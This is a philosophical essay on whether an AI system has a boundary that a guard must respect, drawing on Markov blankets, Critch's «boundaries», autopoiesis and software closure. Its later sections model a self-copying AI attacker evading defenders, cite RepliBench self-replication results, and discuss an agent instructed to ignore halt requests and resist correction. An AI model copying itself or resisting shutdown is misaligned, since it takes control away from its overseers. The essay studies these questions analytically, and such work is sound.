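According to one commentary published with the article, an agent has many boundaries, but this doesn't make them unreal. Nobody should expect a general theory of agents to give a single boundary, the commentary argues, and the extra assumptions that pick one out need not be arbitrary. Clark had argued similarly in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that finding a blanket does indicate some kind of boundary, though a system can have several at once and they can move.

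This seems to me the best reply, at least about what exists. A liver, a person and a family all have boundaries, and nobody concludes from this that people have none. But this reply gives little help to a guard with a rule against violating boundaries. If the chip, the program, the conversation and the data centre all have real boundaries, a rule that covers them all would forbid a technician from closing a crashed program. Somebody still has to decide which boundaries count, and the measurements that revealed them can't show which ones do.

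Another commentary argues that an agent has to treat itself as separate from whatever it is learning about in order to choose actions and learn from their results. The boundary is therefore part of the agent's model as well as the scientist's. For an animal, this gives one boundary a special standing. A language agent, however, may get much of its idea of itself from instructions that describe what it is and which tools it has, so an operator could move the boundary by editing those instructions.

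Menary and Gillett (2022), in *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind*, agree with the article and take its criticism further. They think neither kind of blanket is enough to settle the extended mind debate, which is about whether things outside the head, such as a notebook that someone relies on constantly, can be part of that person's mind. A file where an agent keeps its plans is like that notebook, so the same debate would arise over whether a guard that edits the file has reached inside the agent.

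### Snapshots and histories

Modellers also have to decide how a Markov blanket relates to time. *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* (Aguilera and Buckley, 2022) discusses systems whose activity feeds back into itself. A language agent is such a system because the harness turns the result of each command into the next input.

Suppose a password of ten random letters, worth 47 bits, passes through the agent's input early in a session. An hour later, the password is in both the cache (in V) and the harness's log (in E). Someone who knows only the word now going in or out could learn all 47 bits about the cache by reading the log, so P and A fail badly as a blanket in a snapshot. Critch's formula gives zero infiltration for the same system because its observer already knows the inside and only has to predict what will change next.

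Beck and Ramstead point out that when a system's parts interact only through a boundary, that boundary is usually not a Markov blanket in the system's long-run statistics. They condition on the boundary's whole history instead. Here that history includes the arrival of the password, so the log gives no further information about the cache. The text interface therefore counts as a blanket if the modeller follows changes or histories, but not if the modeller takes snapshots.

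### Following an agent that moves

Abram Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, reported an argument by Sam Eisenstat that a blanket can't follow an agent around. Lakin's summary of Demski's doubts, *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, illustrates the argument with a grasshopper. Suppose each variable in a model describes what is in one small region of space at one moment. A blanket is then a fixed set of regions. The grasshopper may hop left or right, depending on what it sees. A blanket that encloses both possible paths also encloses empty air, and one that encloses only the regions certain to contain the grasshopper loses it when it jumps. In such a model, a blanket works as a boundary only for an agent that sits still or moves on a course fixed in advance.

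Watching which way the grasshopper goes doesn't help to find its blanket, because a blanket depends on the probabilities of everything that might happen, before anyone learns what does happen. Once an observer knows the value of every variable, there is nothing left to learn, so any set of variables trivially separates any two others. A modeller could include a variable for "the grasshopper, wherever it is", but would then have already picked out the grasshopper without using a blanket.

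Operators of large computer systems often move running programs between machines, so the argument applies directly to AI agents. Suppose that the attacker's program runs on machine 1. At each step there is a probability of 0.1 that a scheduler, an ordinary program that shares out the work, has decided to move it permanently to machine 2. The move copies the program exactly and clears the old memory. Infiltration at each step before the move depends on where the modeller draws the line:

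| What counts as the inside | Infiltration per step before the move (bits) |
|---|---|
| The memory of machine 1 | 0.469 |
| The memory of both machines | 0.469 |
| Both machines and the scheduler | 0 |
| The program, wherever it runs | 0 |

If the boundary is drawn around one machine or both, the scheduler contains information about the memory's next state that isn't available inside the boundary. A harmless move and a hidden stop command get exactly the same score if they are equally probable. The score disappears if the boundary includes the scheduler or follows the program when it moves.

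John Wentworth, another researcher who works on the theory of agents, replied to Demski's post by defending boundaries that move with the agent. He thought the argument defined a blanket too narrowly, as a cut through a ready-made graph of places. On his account, any random variable can be a blanket if two groups of variables are independent once its value is known. The temperature of an animal's skin and the light falling on it are valid variables even though the skin moves. Software engineers routinely define things by role in this way. A program refers to its memory by addresses that the system translates into physical locations, so "the program's memory" keeps its meaning when the data move.

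Demski marked his post as no longer endorsed, explaining that its argument had needlessly assumed that a blanket must fit neatly onto a causal model. Wentworth also conceded a point. He thought Eisenstat had shown that the simplest version of the idea lacks an account of where the agent is, because anyone who knows which variables form the blanket presumably knows that already. Demski disagreed, and I think he was right. Someone can know that skin temperature and light form a blanket without knowing where the skin is, just as an administrator can know that a program receives only text without knowing which machine it is on.

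Demski still worries that this repair may lose the difference between input and output because it gives up the link to a causal model. Statistical independence doesn't indicate the direction of influence. In the heater example, the weather and the heater would be just as independent, given the sensor, if the heater influenced the weather instead. Similarly, independence might show that text separates a model from the world without showing which text is perception and which is action, a distinction Critch's definition requires.

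Another participant suggested recovering the direction of causation by building a high-level causal model and a translation from physical states into it, such that setting a high-level variable directly always corresponds to some physical change. Ordinary software comes close to providing this translation. Changing the text on its way into the AI model may change the next command, while changing the command on its way out leaves the computation that produced it unchanged. These tests give the same result on whichever machine runs the program.

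The modeller still chooses the role, and that choice matters more for software than for grasshoppers. If an operator copies the attacker and runs both copies, the definition "the program, wherever it runs" picks out two things. If the harness switches to a different model halfway through, the attacker survives if it is defined as "whatever writes the next word of this conversation", but not if it is defined as "these weights working on this conversation". A guard that makes the switch has therefore either replaced part of the attacker's inside or ended the attacker, depending on the definition.

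### Software that looks for boundaries

Beck and Ramstead's method partly automates the choice. It uses measurements of a system's small parts to label each part, at each moment, as inside an object, on its boundary or in the environment. The labels can change, but a part can't pass from the inside to the environment without being on the boundary in between. The method favours labellings that give a simple account of the whole system's behaviour. Because the labels can change, Eisenstat's problem doesn't arise.

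One test used Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which five balls hang in a row and a swinging ball at one end sends out a ball at the other. An older method with fixed blankets found a single object centred on the middle ball, however the balls were moving. The new method found two common solutions:

- In the more frequent one, the object was whichever balls were swinging, on either side, and the nearly stationary balls were the environment. Balls belonged to the boundary only briefly, around a collision, so most of the time no ball was on the boundary at all.
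- In the other, the stationary balls were the boundary between a swinging object on one side and an environment on the other.

Beck and Ramstead point out that people also see the toy in both ways, as one pendulum or as two groups of balls that interact.

For the burning fuse, they simulated 200 flames and recorded fuel, oxygen supply and temperature at 200 points along the fuse and at 800 moments. The best solution labelled the burning zone as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary. These labels travelled along the fuse although no piece of fuse moved, and when one flame went out, its object disappeared. This is encouraging for tracking a program through a data centre, since a program, like a flame, can persist while the material that carries it changes. Some runs wrongly labelled the burnt stretch behind the flame as the object and the hot zone as its boundary, but these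 solutions scored lower. Oddly, the variable for the inside of the flame tracked how much heat it gave off, while the variable for the environment tracked where the flame was.

In the other two tests, the objects were harder to recognise. In one, a single point moved chaotically between two regions, and the method labelled it "object" in one region and "environment" in the other. The other test simulated a swarm of particles that forms something like a cell. The method could use up to eleven objects and found five, including an early simple membrane and a later complex one, which an onlooker might call the same membrane at two stages. Some particles in between changed labels repeatedly.

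These simulations show that an automatic method can follow something that moves and often finds what a person would find, but not that it finds the one true division. Beck and Ramstead claim no "metaphysical significance" for the labels, which they value for prediction and compression. They also warn that their present version, which treats the underlying dynamics as linear, sorts systems sensibly but can't be relied on to predict them. If someone ran it on an AI agent, the result would still depend on the choice of measurements, and Newton's cradle suggests that even one set of measurements could support two good answers.

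### Where engineers draw the line

In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, an agent receives observations and chooses actions according to a rule called its policy. Beck and Ramstead observe that the user usually decides where to draw the line between the agent and everything else. Agents with the same policy then count as equivalent, even if their internal workings differ.

Engineers who build language agents draw this line in different places. The 2026 paper on the language model MiniMax-M2 counts the harness as part of the environment, which makes sense for a company that trains the model and lets others build the harness. A 2025 survey of language agents counts whatever the agent can modify as part of the agent. This is useful to a designer who wants to know which parts an agent could improve by itself, which may include its notes, its tools and sometimes the harness's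 code.

The two definitions disagree about ordinary defensive measures:

| What the guard does | Harness in the environment | Agent includes what it can modify |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the attacker a false reply | Perception | Perception |
| Deletes the attacker's notes file | Changes the environment | Reaches inside the agent |
| Kills the harness | Changes the environment | Reaches inside the agent if it can edit the harness |
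| Restores a database that the attacker can overwrite | Changes the environment | Reaches inside the agent |

The last row is absurd as a verdict on a burglary, since picking a lock doesn't make the house part of the burglar. If an agent includes everything it can modify, it grows with every file it gains permission to change, and a victim who repaired their own records would violate the agent's boundary. The survey's definition wasn't meant for such judgments, but the case shows that a definition that works in engineering can still be no use in a rule about harm.

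In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), David Abel and colleagues argued more generally that whether a system is an agent can only be measured relative to a frame of reference, because each of the properties that make something an agent depends on the frame. If they are right, engineers could disagree about where an agent ends without any of them being wrong, just as two travellers can disagree about how fast a train is moving.

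### Counting bits

Critch replies to the charge of arbitrariness that people can agree on boundaries by counting bits. In the example of the moving program, people who measure infiltration separately, using the same time step and probabilities, will all get 0.469 bits for the memory of machine 1 and for both machines together, so they will all reject those lines. This agreement counts against the strongest form of the view, that any line is as good as any other.

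The measurers will also all get zero infiltration for two different lines, one around the program and one around both machines and the scheduler. They have no reason based on the bit count to prefer either line, but the choice determines whether the scheduler, when it closes the program, is reaching in from outside or making an internal change, much as a body sheds a cell. Infiltration is also zero for a chip that stays switched off and for the whole world, which has nothing outside it. The measurers also have to agree on the probabilities and the length of the step before they start, because if a step lasts a whole call to the model, ordinary reading counts as infiltration.

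Bruineberg and colleagues' comparison with contour lines is useful here in a way they didn't intend. No physical line runs around a hill at 200 metres, but surveyors who agree on sea level and line spacing will draw nearly the same map because the heights are real. Influence between the parts of a computer system is also real, and interventions can reveal it. I would therefore expect independent measurers to agree on one boundary for an AI system if they first settled on a step, a set of probabilities and a purpose, and otherwise to agree only on a shortlist of candidates.

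A person's boundary also depends in principle on the model chosen, but this rarely causes trouble. Skin, nerves and the immune system mark out roughly the same region and move together, so people measuring for different purposes usually draw roughly the same boundary. In an AI agent, the boundaries around the weights, the conversation, the program and the hardware do not coincide. Critch's condition (d) requires that a system's own decisions keep its boundary in existence, which would rule out a switched-off chip. It might also rule out a program that a scheduler moves around, since the program does nothing to keep itself running.

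## The view that a system must maintain its own boundary

On this view, a system has a boundary of the relevant kind only if its own activity maintains both the boundary and what is inside it. A rock's surface is nearly as good a boundary as a switched-off chip's, since whatever affects the inside usually passes through the surface first, and it may last millions of years longer than anyone's skin. But nobody proposes that AI systems should respect the boundaries of rocks. A cracked rock stays cracked, whereas a cut finger heals itself.

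For an AI attacker, this view shifts the question from what text passes in and out to who keeps the attacker running.

### Why separation is not enough

Statistical separation exists almost everywhere. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) proved in *Causal blankets* that every process with two parts has a layer of perceptions and actions between them. Their method finds the left part's actions by grouping together its histories that lead to the same predictions about the right part. Grouping the right part's histories by their predictions about the left part gives the left part's perceptions. The method always gives exactly one answer, even for systems that never reach a steady state, so it will find perceptions and actions for the two halves of a rock.

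They also measure how well this description fits a given case. Suppose both parts copy the same hidden coin toss at every step. Past tosses don't help predict the next one, so the layer between the parts carries no information. But the parts match perfectly, so they share one bit per step that the layer can't account for. The larger this remainder, the worse the description fits. This is a sensible test of a perception-action loop, but two rocks lying on a shelf would also pass it.

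Lewandowski and colleagues, whose grid worlds give every finite patch a boundary, add a quantity called interactivity. It is high when a system's future behaviour is complex but becomes predictable to someone who knows its past. A rock should score low because its behaviour is simple, and random noise should score low because its past doesn't help predict its future. Interactivity therefore excludes the rock without requiring a system to maintain itself. A program that keeps learning on a rented server could score well even if other people did everything needed to keep it running.

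### Condition (d) as a fixed point

Critch's condition (d) is that a system's decisions perpetuate the system as he defines it. This describes a fixed point, which is a value that a procedure returns unchanged, as squaring 1 gives 1. Here the procedure starts with a description of a system and its way of deciding, lets the system decide, and returns the description that fits afterwards. A system meets the condition if the original description still fits.

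*«Boundaries», Part 3a* gives a mathematical version of this view with two conditions. A decision rule must predict the system well over some stretch of time, and the system's state and actions at each moment must not greatly reduce the rule's accuracy, then or later. For example, someone who knowingly drinks poison may be following their decision rule exactly, but soon afterwards no such rule describes them.

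This version is weaker than the verbal one. "Stay as you are" predicts a rock very well, and nothing the rock does spoils the prediction, so the rock seems to pass. Excluding it requires reading "perpetuates" to mean that the system's decisions help keep it going. Garrabrant's comment under the post supports this stronger reading. He agreed with Critch that an agent should put some of its effort into maintaining its boundary, because its integrity as an agent depends on this.

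Under the stronger reading, one could test a system by replacing its actions with idle ones, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether its boundary fails sooner. A bacterium would starve and a person would die of thirst within days, but a rock would last just as long.

Friston and his followers describe an organism as minimising surprise, whereas Critch thinks that many organisms settle for what is good enough on one objective, which can save energy for other goals. In his view, organisms exist because they tend to perpetuate their functioning as decision-makers. This account applies more easily to software, since a program that moves to another machine loses all its physical parts but keeps its way of deciding.

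If an agent's weights are the parameters of its decision rule, retraining the agent replaces the rule, so the old system has not survived. If the weights belong to V, retraining changes the agent's internal state, as when a person learns something. Condition (d) leaves this choice to the modeller, so the modeller's choice determines whether an attacker that retrained itself has ended itself or learned.

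### Autopoiesis

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had made a similar demand half a century earlier. In the early 1970s, they coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self-making", for what they took to be the mark of life. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, including the border that holds it together. In a cell, chemical reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals close enough for the reactions to continue. A car factory also runs on a network of processes, but it is not autopoietic because those processes produce cars rather than the factory's own components.

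Critch requires only that a system's decisions keep it going, whereas Maturana and Varela require it to make its own parts. A biological virus perpetuates itself, but it makes nothing until it enters a cell, and then the cell's machinery builds the copies. Biologists who use Maturana and Varela's idea therefore usually deny that viruses are autopoietic.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer used this tradition to criticize the free energy principle in 2022. A Markov blanket shows which variables are independent of which others, but not which processes produce which others, and self-production depends on the latter. They also objected that Friston's mathematics describes a system by the states it tends to stay in, while living things change what they have to keep constant as they develop. The philosopher Kathryn Nave has similarly argued that organisms survive by continually replacing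 their own material, so a model with a fixed list of parts leaves out the activity that makes them alive. Friston and his colleagues have since restated the principle in more general terms, but whether the new versions meet these objections is still disputed.

No present AI system meets this stricter standard. Software makes none of its own chips, power supplies or cables, and when a program is copied, somebody else's machine writes it into somebody else's memory. In this respect a program is more like a virus than a cell. A critic of the proposals therefore has a better chance with Critch's condition, which is easier to meet.

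### Three systems measured against condition (d)

A running AI system could be a chatbot answering one user, an agent that a company runs for weeks to maintain its software, or an attacker that copies itself to new machines and obtains its own computing power.

| What condition (d) involves | Chatbot | Long-running agent | Self-copying attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision rule predicts the system well | Yes | Mostly, though the operator may switch models | Yes for each copy, but copies diverge as their contexts do |
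| The boundary stays in place | Yes, because the provider's software enforces it | Yes, because the operator's harness enforces it | Partly through a harness that the attacker itself installed |
| Perception and action stay distinct | Yes | Yes, though notes that it writes come back later as input | Yes, unless it rewrites its harness |
| Its own decisions prolong all this | Hardly at all within a conversation | A little | Yes, if it makes copies faster than defenders remove them |
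| The environment is hospitable | Yes, by design | Yes, while the operator pays | Only until someone notices |

The fourth row matters most. The chatbot's separation from other programs depends on the operating system, which gives each program its own memory, and on the technicians and electricity contracts that keep the machines on. If someone replaced all the chatbot's replies with blanks, the server would run as before. The long-running agent comes a little closer to maintaining its own boundary, since it may restart a crashed job, save notes for its next session or stay within its budget, but its operator can undo all of that by closing an account.

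The attacker does some of this work itself, and simple arithmetic shows how much difference that can make. Suppose that defenders find and remove each copy with probability 0.2 a day. An attacker that stays on one machine has a 0.8¹⁰ chance of lasting ten days, or about 11 per cent. Now suppose that every copy that survives a day makes one more. Let s be the probability that the line descending from one copy eventually dies out. Either the defenders remove that copy on the first day or it becomes two copies, both of whose lines must die out:

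s = 0.2 + 0.8s²

The solutions are 1 and 0.25, and the smaller is the probability that the attack dies out. The attack has a 75 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, and its chance of lasting ten days is practically the same. If its actions were replaced with idle ones, its chance of lasting ten days would be 11 per cent, so by the replacement test this attacker does a great deal to maintain itself.

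The calculation assumes that defenders find each copy independently and that the attacker never runs out of machines. Real defenders who learn to recognise one copy can often find the rest, which would make the attacker's chances much worse.

The line of copies survives here, but each copy remains as easy to delete as before. Critch notes that an agent reasoning by functional decision theory, which treats a decision as the output of a function that several systems may be computing, draws the boundary of itself around everything that runs the same function. If the attacker is the whole line, deleting one copy resembles killing one cell of a body. If each copy is a separate system, it puts most of its effort into making other systems and may do little to prolong its own existence.

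An attacker that copies itself may also copy only part of the system it needs to run. An agent that runs on a provider's model can copy its harness and context, but the copies still depend on the provider, which can stop them all at once. An attacker avoids this dependence only if it also has the weights and chips that can run them.

### Evidence on self-copying

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published RepliBench, a set of tests for this ability. RepliBench divides self-copying into four skills: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, starting a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there for a long time. The institute tested five leading models on 20 groups of tasks in controlled settings.

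The best of the five, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so on nine groups. This scoring is generous, because a model that succeeds on 7 per cent of its tries has an even chance of at least one success in ten. Failed tries have no consequences in a test, but on a defended network any of them might raise an alarm.

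The models did well at setting up rented machines and at obtaining weights protected by simple security. They had trouble passing cloud companies' identity checks and leaving behind copies that would keep running reliably. Condition (d) depends on that last skill, because a copy that soon crashes does not perpetuate the system. The institute concluded that the models it had tested were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly.

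In December 2025, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests above 60 per cent, up from about 5 per cent in 2023. It still judged that an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Newer models probably do better, so these figures cannot show what an attacker could manage in late 2026.

By the same arithmetic, a success rate on separate tasks is a poor guide to survival. If each surviving copy succeeds in making another on a fraction c of days, the attack has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if 0.8 × (1 + c) is greater than 1, so c must exceed 0.25. A copying rate of 60 per cent would be enough. But if making a copy takes all four skills in a row, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of success, the rate is 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent, and the attack eventually dies out. An attacker may not have to repeat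 every step for every copy, which would raise the rate, while quicker defenders would raise the threshold. If defenders removed half of all copies each day, the attack would eventually die out even if every surviving copy made another each day.

A rule that protects whatever meets condition (d) would, oddly, protect an attacker on a badly defended network but not the same attacker on a well-defended one.

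### Whether software has borders of its own

All of this assumes that there is a program for the attacker's activity to maintain. Someone might object that the chips are the only physical things present, and that "the program" is a convenient way to describe what they do. Three accounts are relevant to this objection.

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the account most favourable to software. When a computer runs the instruction c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on the state of particular electrons in the transistors. Rosas and colleagues call a level of description causally closed if everything that makes a difference to its future already appears at that level, and they treat such levels as software.

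To make this exact, let X be the detailed process and Z a summary of it. Z is informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the past of X does:

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

Causal closure looks like a stronger requirement. It requires that sorting the past by what it implies for the future of Z yields the same distinctions whether one uses every detail of X or only Z. The first theorem proves that the two kinds of closure are equivalent. The second proves that if Z summarises only the present state of X, closure also implies that the simplest machine able to generate Z is a simplified version of the simplest machine able to generate X. A closed level therefore carries out a definite part of the whole computation. The third identifies where such levels exist. The detailed process must have states that can be merged without making the merged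 process depend on its earlier history, whatever the starting state.

Their gas example illustrates closure. Forty molecules are in two connected chambers. At each step one molecule, chosen at random, moves to the other chamber with probability 0.5. If 30 are on the left, the number on the left falls to 29 with probability 0.375, rises to 31 with probability 0.125 and otherwise stays the same. These probabilities are the same whichever 30 molecules are on the left, so the count is a closed level. They found closed levels in several other systems, including a simple neural network that retrieves memories. In that network, how the similarity between the present pattern and the stored ones changes does not depend on which individual neurons are firing.

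A running language model is a good candidate for closure, because its next output depends on the numbers in memory and hardly ever on which cells of which chip hold them. But a boundary has to separate a program from the program next to it, and closure only separates a level from the levels beneath it. Under the theory, one system also has many closed levels, from fine to coarse, and none of them is singled out as the system itself. The theory does handle exact copies of a process well, since Rosas and colleagues treat them as the same computation, but two copies of an attacker in different conversations would soon differ.

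Closure also does not require self-maintenance. A quantity that never changes is closed, and so is pure noise, although the theory classes both as trivial computations in most cases. Rosas and colleagues mention that theoretical biologists have often regarded causal closure as necessary but not sufficient for living systems. People outside the system may even maintain its closure. Suppose that a failing memory chip stops a program once in 1,000 steps, and that a sensor would show the fault one step in advance. Knowing the chip's state then improves the forecast of the program by about 0.011 bits per step, so the program is not quite closed. Technicians who replace failing chips reduce that figure and so bring the program closer to closure.

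The theorems assume discrete states and statistics that stay the same over time, and a temporary attack violates the second assumption. The guarantees about interventions hold only if one observes the whole detailed process. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the necessary machines is hard for large systems, so one could not simply run their method on a data centre.

Wanja Wiese, a philosopher of mind, has argued from the free energy principle that conventional computers have the wrong kind of causal flow. In an organism, some internal states act directly on the boundary, and some boundary states act directly on the inside. In a conventional computer that simulates the organism, the numbers representing the inside, the boundary and the environment all sit in memory and can affect one another only through the processor. In principle, someone could move a brain unchanged into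 another body, and the same holds for a silicon brain with the right wiring. Nobody could do this with the hardware that runs a simulated brain, because no separate piece of hardware runs only the brain.

Wiese doesn't prove a theorem about this, and he writes about consciousness, not safety. He assumes that conscious organisms fit the free energy principle and suggests causal flow as a plausible necessary condition for consciousness, which machines that don't separate memory from processing might meet. He concedes that he has no decisive argument against the objection that moving the software to a robot should be enough. Critch's definition supports that objection. Its four parts need not be distinct regions, so a program can keep its boundary even if every influence on it passes through a shared processor, as long as the processor carries nothing else into the program. Rounding differences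 on busy chips show that this condition is nearly but not exactly met.

Another of Wiese's conditions comes closer to (d). It requires a system to sustain its existence partly through its own computations. A simulated creature that hunts for simulated food fails, because the computer stays on whether or not the creature eats. Wiese thinks this condition may be too strong for consciousness. A self-copying attacker partly meets it, since its computations determine which physical machines go on running it, although the machines would exist without it. The attacker also has less at stake than an animal, because anyone who has kept its weights and context can restart it years after it is deleted. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calls computation of this kind "immortal", because the same weights can run again on any suitable hardware.

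The third account is integrated information theory, a contested theory of consciousness. It identifies a conscious system with a set of physical units whose joint power to affect one another, measured by a number called Φ (phi), is greater than that of any overlapping set. As *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out, the theory therefore also specifies how to divide up the world. These divisions do not depend on a modeller's choices, but they do not match the boundaries of programs. A transistor's behaviour depends on only a few others, so the theory's founders expected a digital computer to have very low Φ whatever program it ran. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a computer would probably break up into many parts with no meaningful causal structure.

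*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) gives this claim stronger support. It applies the theory to pairs of systems built from simple on-off units, in which one system, a basic stored-program computer, simulates the other with full functional equivalence. The two systems differed in the structures that the theory identifies with experience, regardless of what the simulated system did. Because the calculation covers only a very simple computer, extending the result to a data centre requires accepting the theory and assuming that size makes no difference.

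*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) discusses a challenge to integrated information theory from the philosopher David Chalmers. The theory defines causal structure in terms of simple probabilistic machines, some of which have a Φ above zero. A conventional computer can implement those machines, so Chalmers asked why it lacks their causal structure. The theory's answer is that causal power belongs to the physical connections, not to anything that runs on top of them. The calculation by Findlay and colleagues illustrates this answer but gives no independent reason to accept it. Someone who agrees with Rosas and colleagues that a closed level has causes of its own will not be persuaded.

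The theory also implies that a guard could not learn where the theory would draw an attacker's border by testing the attacker's behaviour, because a network without feedback loops has a Φ of zero but can reproduce the input and output of any other network. Whether the attacker feels anything affects what a defender owes it, but not whether its program maintains itself.

### Dependence on surroundings

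An obvious objection to requiring self-maintenance is that nothing maintains itself without outside help. Bacteria need sugar and warmth, and most people would not survive long without farmers, water engineers and doctors. If a chatbot fails the requirement because it depends on a data centre, people should fail it too because they depend on others for food, water and medical care.

Critch expects every living system to need a hospitable environment, which he calls its niche, so on his account dependence alone does not count against a system. The system must still do its share of maintaining its boundary. A bacterium does this by building its membrane from the sugar it takes in. A chatbot takes in text but has no part in keeping its memory separate from that of other programs.

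But over a longer period, a chatbot does do a share of the work of keeping itself going. Critch also discusses niches in connection with jobs, and a chatbot has something like a job. Its good answers bring in the money that pays for its electricity, and if the model began replying with gibberish, its provider would lose customers and withdraw it within days. Sheep similarly survive in large numbers because shepherds find them useful. But a sheep also grows its own skin, so the comparison fails by the standard of autopoiesis. It is harder to dismiss by Critch's standard, at least for the model as a whole, though a single conversation still does nothing to keep itself going.

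A participant in the discussion of Critch's post raised harder cases. A baby acquires its boundaries gradually, from before birth to perhaps the age of 20, and a dying person may lose the ability to act over years. A newborn cannot feed itself, although its crying brings people who will, and a patient under general anaesthetic makes no decisions. Both meet the biological standard because their cells keep rebuilding their membranes. The patient would fail a test that looked only at decisions, and using condition (d) as the test for protection would exclude a person when they most need it.

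The self-copying attacker does more than the patient or the newborn to keep itself in existence by its own decisions. Like a tapeworm in a host's body, it maintains itself well inside other people's computers. The owners can make those computers inhospitable by repairing a security flaw or changing a password, without reaching inside the attacker.

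## The view that the rules cover every system with a boundary

Suppose that an AI attacker has a boundary by any test. A guard whose rule forbids violating boundaries still has to know whose boundaries the rule covers. On the broadest reading, it covers every system that has one, from a bacterium to a government, including the AI attacker. Critch's writings come closest to this reading, but he does not conclude from it that a defender must spare an AI attacker, and no published proposal appears to do so. That conclusion can be inferred from the broad reading, though some of what Critch has written counts against it.

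### Critch's case for a general rule

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, avoided writing that humans "prefer" others to respect a boundary, because he wanted boundaries to be a more basic idea than preferences. Observers can only infer preferences from behaviour, but they can count bits directly, and a rule based on those counts need not mention humans.

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he also gave a reason to expect many kinds of system to accept the rule. He guessed that when living systems form colonies, they tend to develop standard protocols for respecting one another's boundaries. He reasoned that parties agree more easily on what they can state in shared terms, and that mutual information and causation mean the same to everyone. He called this speculation and thought there might be a theorem behind it, but he did not prove one.

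Encultured AI, a start-up that Critch helped to found, claimed in its 2022 plan that some principles for respecting boundaries are not unique to humans and are simple enough to transfer "across species and scales of organization". Its evidence comes mostly from biology. Michael Levin, a biologist, found that opening and closing the channels between neighbouring cells can make healthy cells form tumours, or return genetically cancerous cells to normal behaviour, without changing their genes. Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist, traced many emotions common to mammals to brain structures they also share, and the founders think some of these emotions help animals manage the boundaries between individuals. They also mention people who have learned to get along with lions and bees, but only as illustrations. Software has neither cell channels nor a mammalian brain, so this evidence supports transfer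 between species much better than transfer to machines.

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) gave an argument that does not depend on biology. He imagined civilisations that can never exchange a signal but can still reason about one another. Each could ask which norms nearly all of them would accept, without simulating any particular civilisation. He thinks respect for boundaries is a strong candidate, because moral beings need boundaries to exist and function. He defines respecting a boundary as approaching it only with the consent of the person or entity on the other side. A norm against entering someone's home without permission is therefore about boundaries, unlike a norm in favour of copying this season's fashions.

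A reviewer on the forum where Critch published the essay found the central role of boundaries only somewhat plausible, because Critch had so far produced little compelling mathematics supporting it. The reviewer added that distant civilisations might share norms that depend on circumstances nobody on Earth knows about. Another gap matters more for the guard. The argument is about which beings would accept the norm, and beings that agree to respect one another's boundaries need not agree to respect those of bacteria. Critch also suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey such norms.

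### Crossing and violation

The general reading would be unworkable if it forbade every crossing, because living things constantly cross one another's boundaries. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* gives the example of two paramecia, single-celled organisms that Critch names Alex and Bailey. Alex's way of deciding leads it to open its boundary and exchange DNA with Bailey. If Alex does this without disrupting Bailey's way of deciding, and Bailey also opens up, the DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. Alex would violate the boundary if it pierced Bailey and forced the DNA in.

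Neither paramecium can consent in the ordinary sense. The decision rule takes the place of consent, so the distinction can apply to things that have no language and perhaps no mind. An AI system also has a decision rule, and Critch applies the idea to AI systems when he discusses corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to cooperate when its makers correct it.

Critch describes corrigibility in terms of two boundaries. A corrigible system lets people cross the boundary around its processing to shut it down, stop an action before it happens or rewrite some of its code. It also respects the boundary around people's thinking, so it doesn't manipulate them while they decide whether to correct it. The boundary around an incorrigible system's processing is "too-well-defended" for people to get through.

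This passage supports half of the general reading. Critch clearly thinks that an AI system's processing can have a boundary and that shutting the system down crosses it. But he presents such crossings as part of what a good design allows, and a boundary can be too well defended only if somebody should be able to cross it. He wants a theory of how and when an AI system should open its boundary, and he looks for examples among people, who routinely let friends and neighbours change their preferences.

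### Why resistance seems to strengthen a claim

Together, the paramecia example and the passage on corrigibility have an awkward result, because they seem to give a worse-behaved AI system a stronger claim against being stopped. A system that accepts correction is like Bailey in that opening up is part of how it decides, so stopping it is not a violation. Stopping a system that resists correction overrides how it decides, which is what counts as a violation.

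Critch gives no formula for a violation, but his measure of how badly a decision rule describes a system can serve as one. Suppose two agents run on the same model and each crashes for no visible reason once in 1,000 steps. One has instructions to halt when asked and obeys them 99 times in 100. The other has instructions to ignore such requests. A guard asks each agent to halt and makes sure that it does.

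The first agent's rule gave halting a probability of 0.99, so the surprise is log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.01 bits. The second agent's rule allowed only for rare crashes, so its surprise is about 10 bits, as it was for the hidden stop flag. If a guard stops the agents without asking, the surprise is 10 bits for both, because neither rule predicts a halt when no request has arrived. By this measure the guard should ask first, but asking reduces the surprise only for the agent that would agree to halt.

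The two agents differ by only one line of instructions, which anyone building an attacker could easily add. Condition (d) also favors the system that resists deletion, since that system does more to keep itself in existence. If a guard had a strict rule against boundary violations, the people it was built to stop would find it easiest to disarm.

How much an act overrides someone's will is a separate question from whether the act is wrong. An arrest overrides a burglar's will more if he struggles than if he goes quietly, but nobody thinks struggling gives him a better claim to stay free. Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, gives a way to keep the two questions apart. He treats judgments such as "killing is bad" as pro tanto, meaning that the killing counts against a plan but other considerations may outweigh it. He expects people to disagree about exceptions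 such as war, self-defence and emergencies, and doesn't try to settle them.

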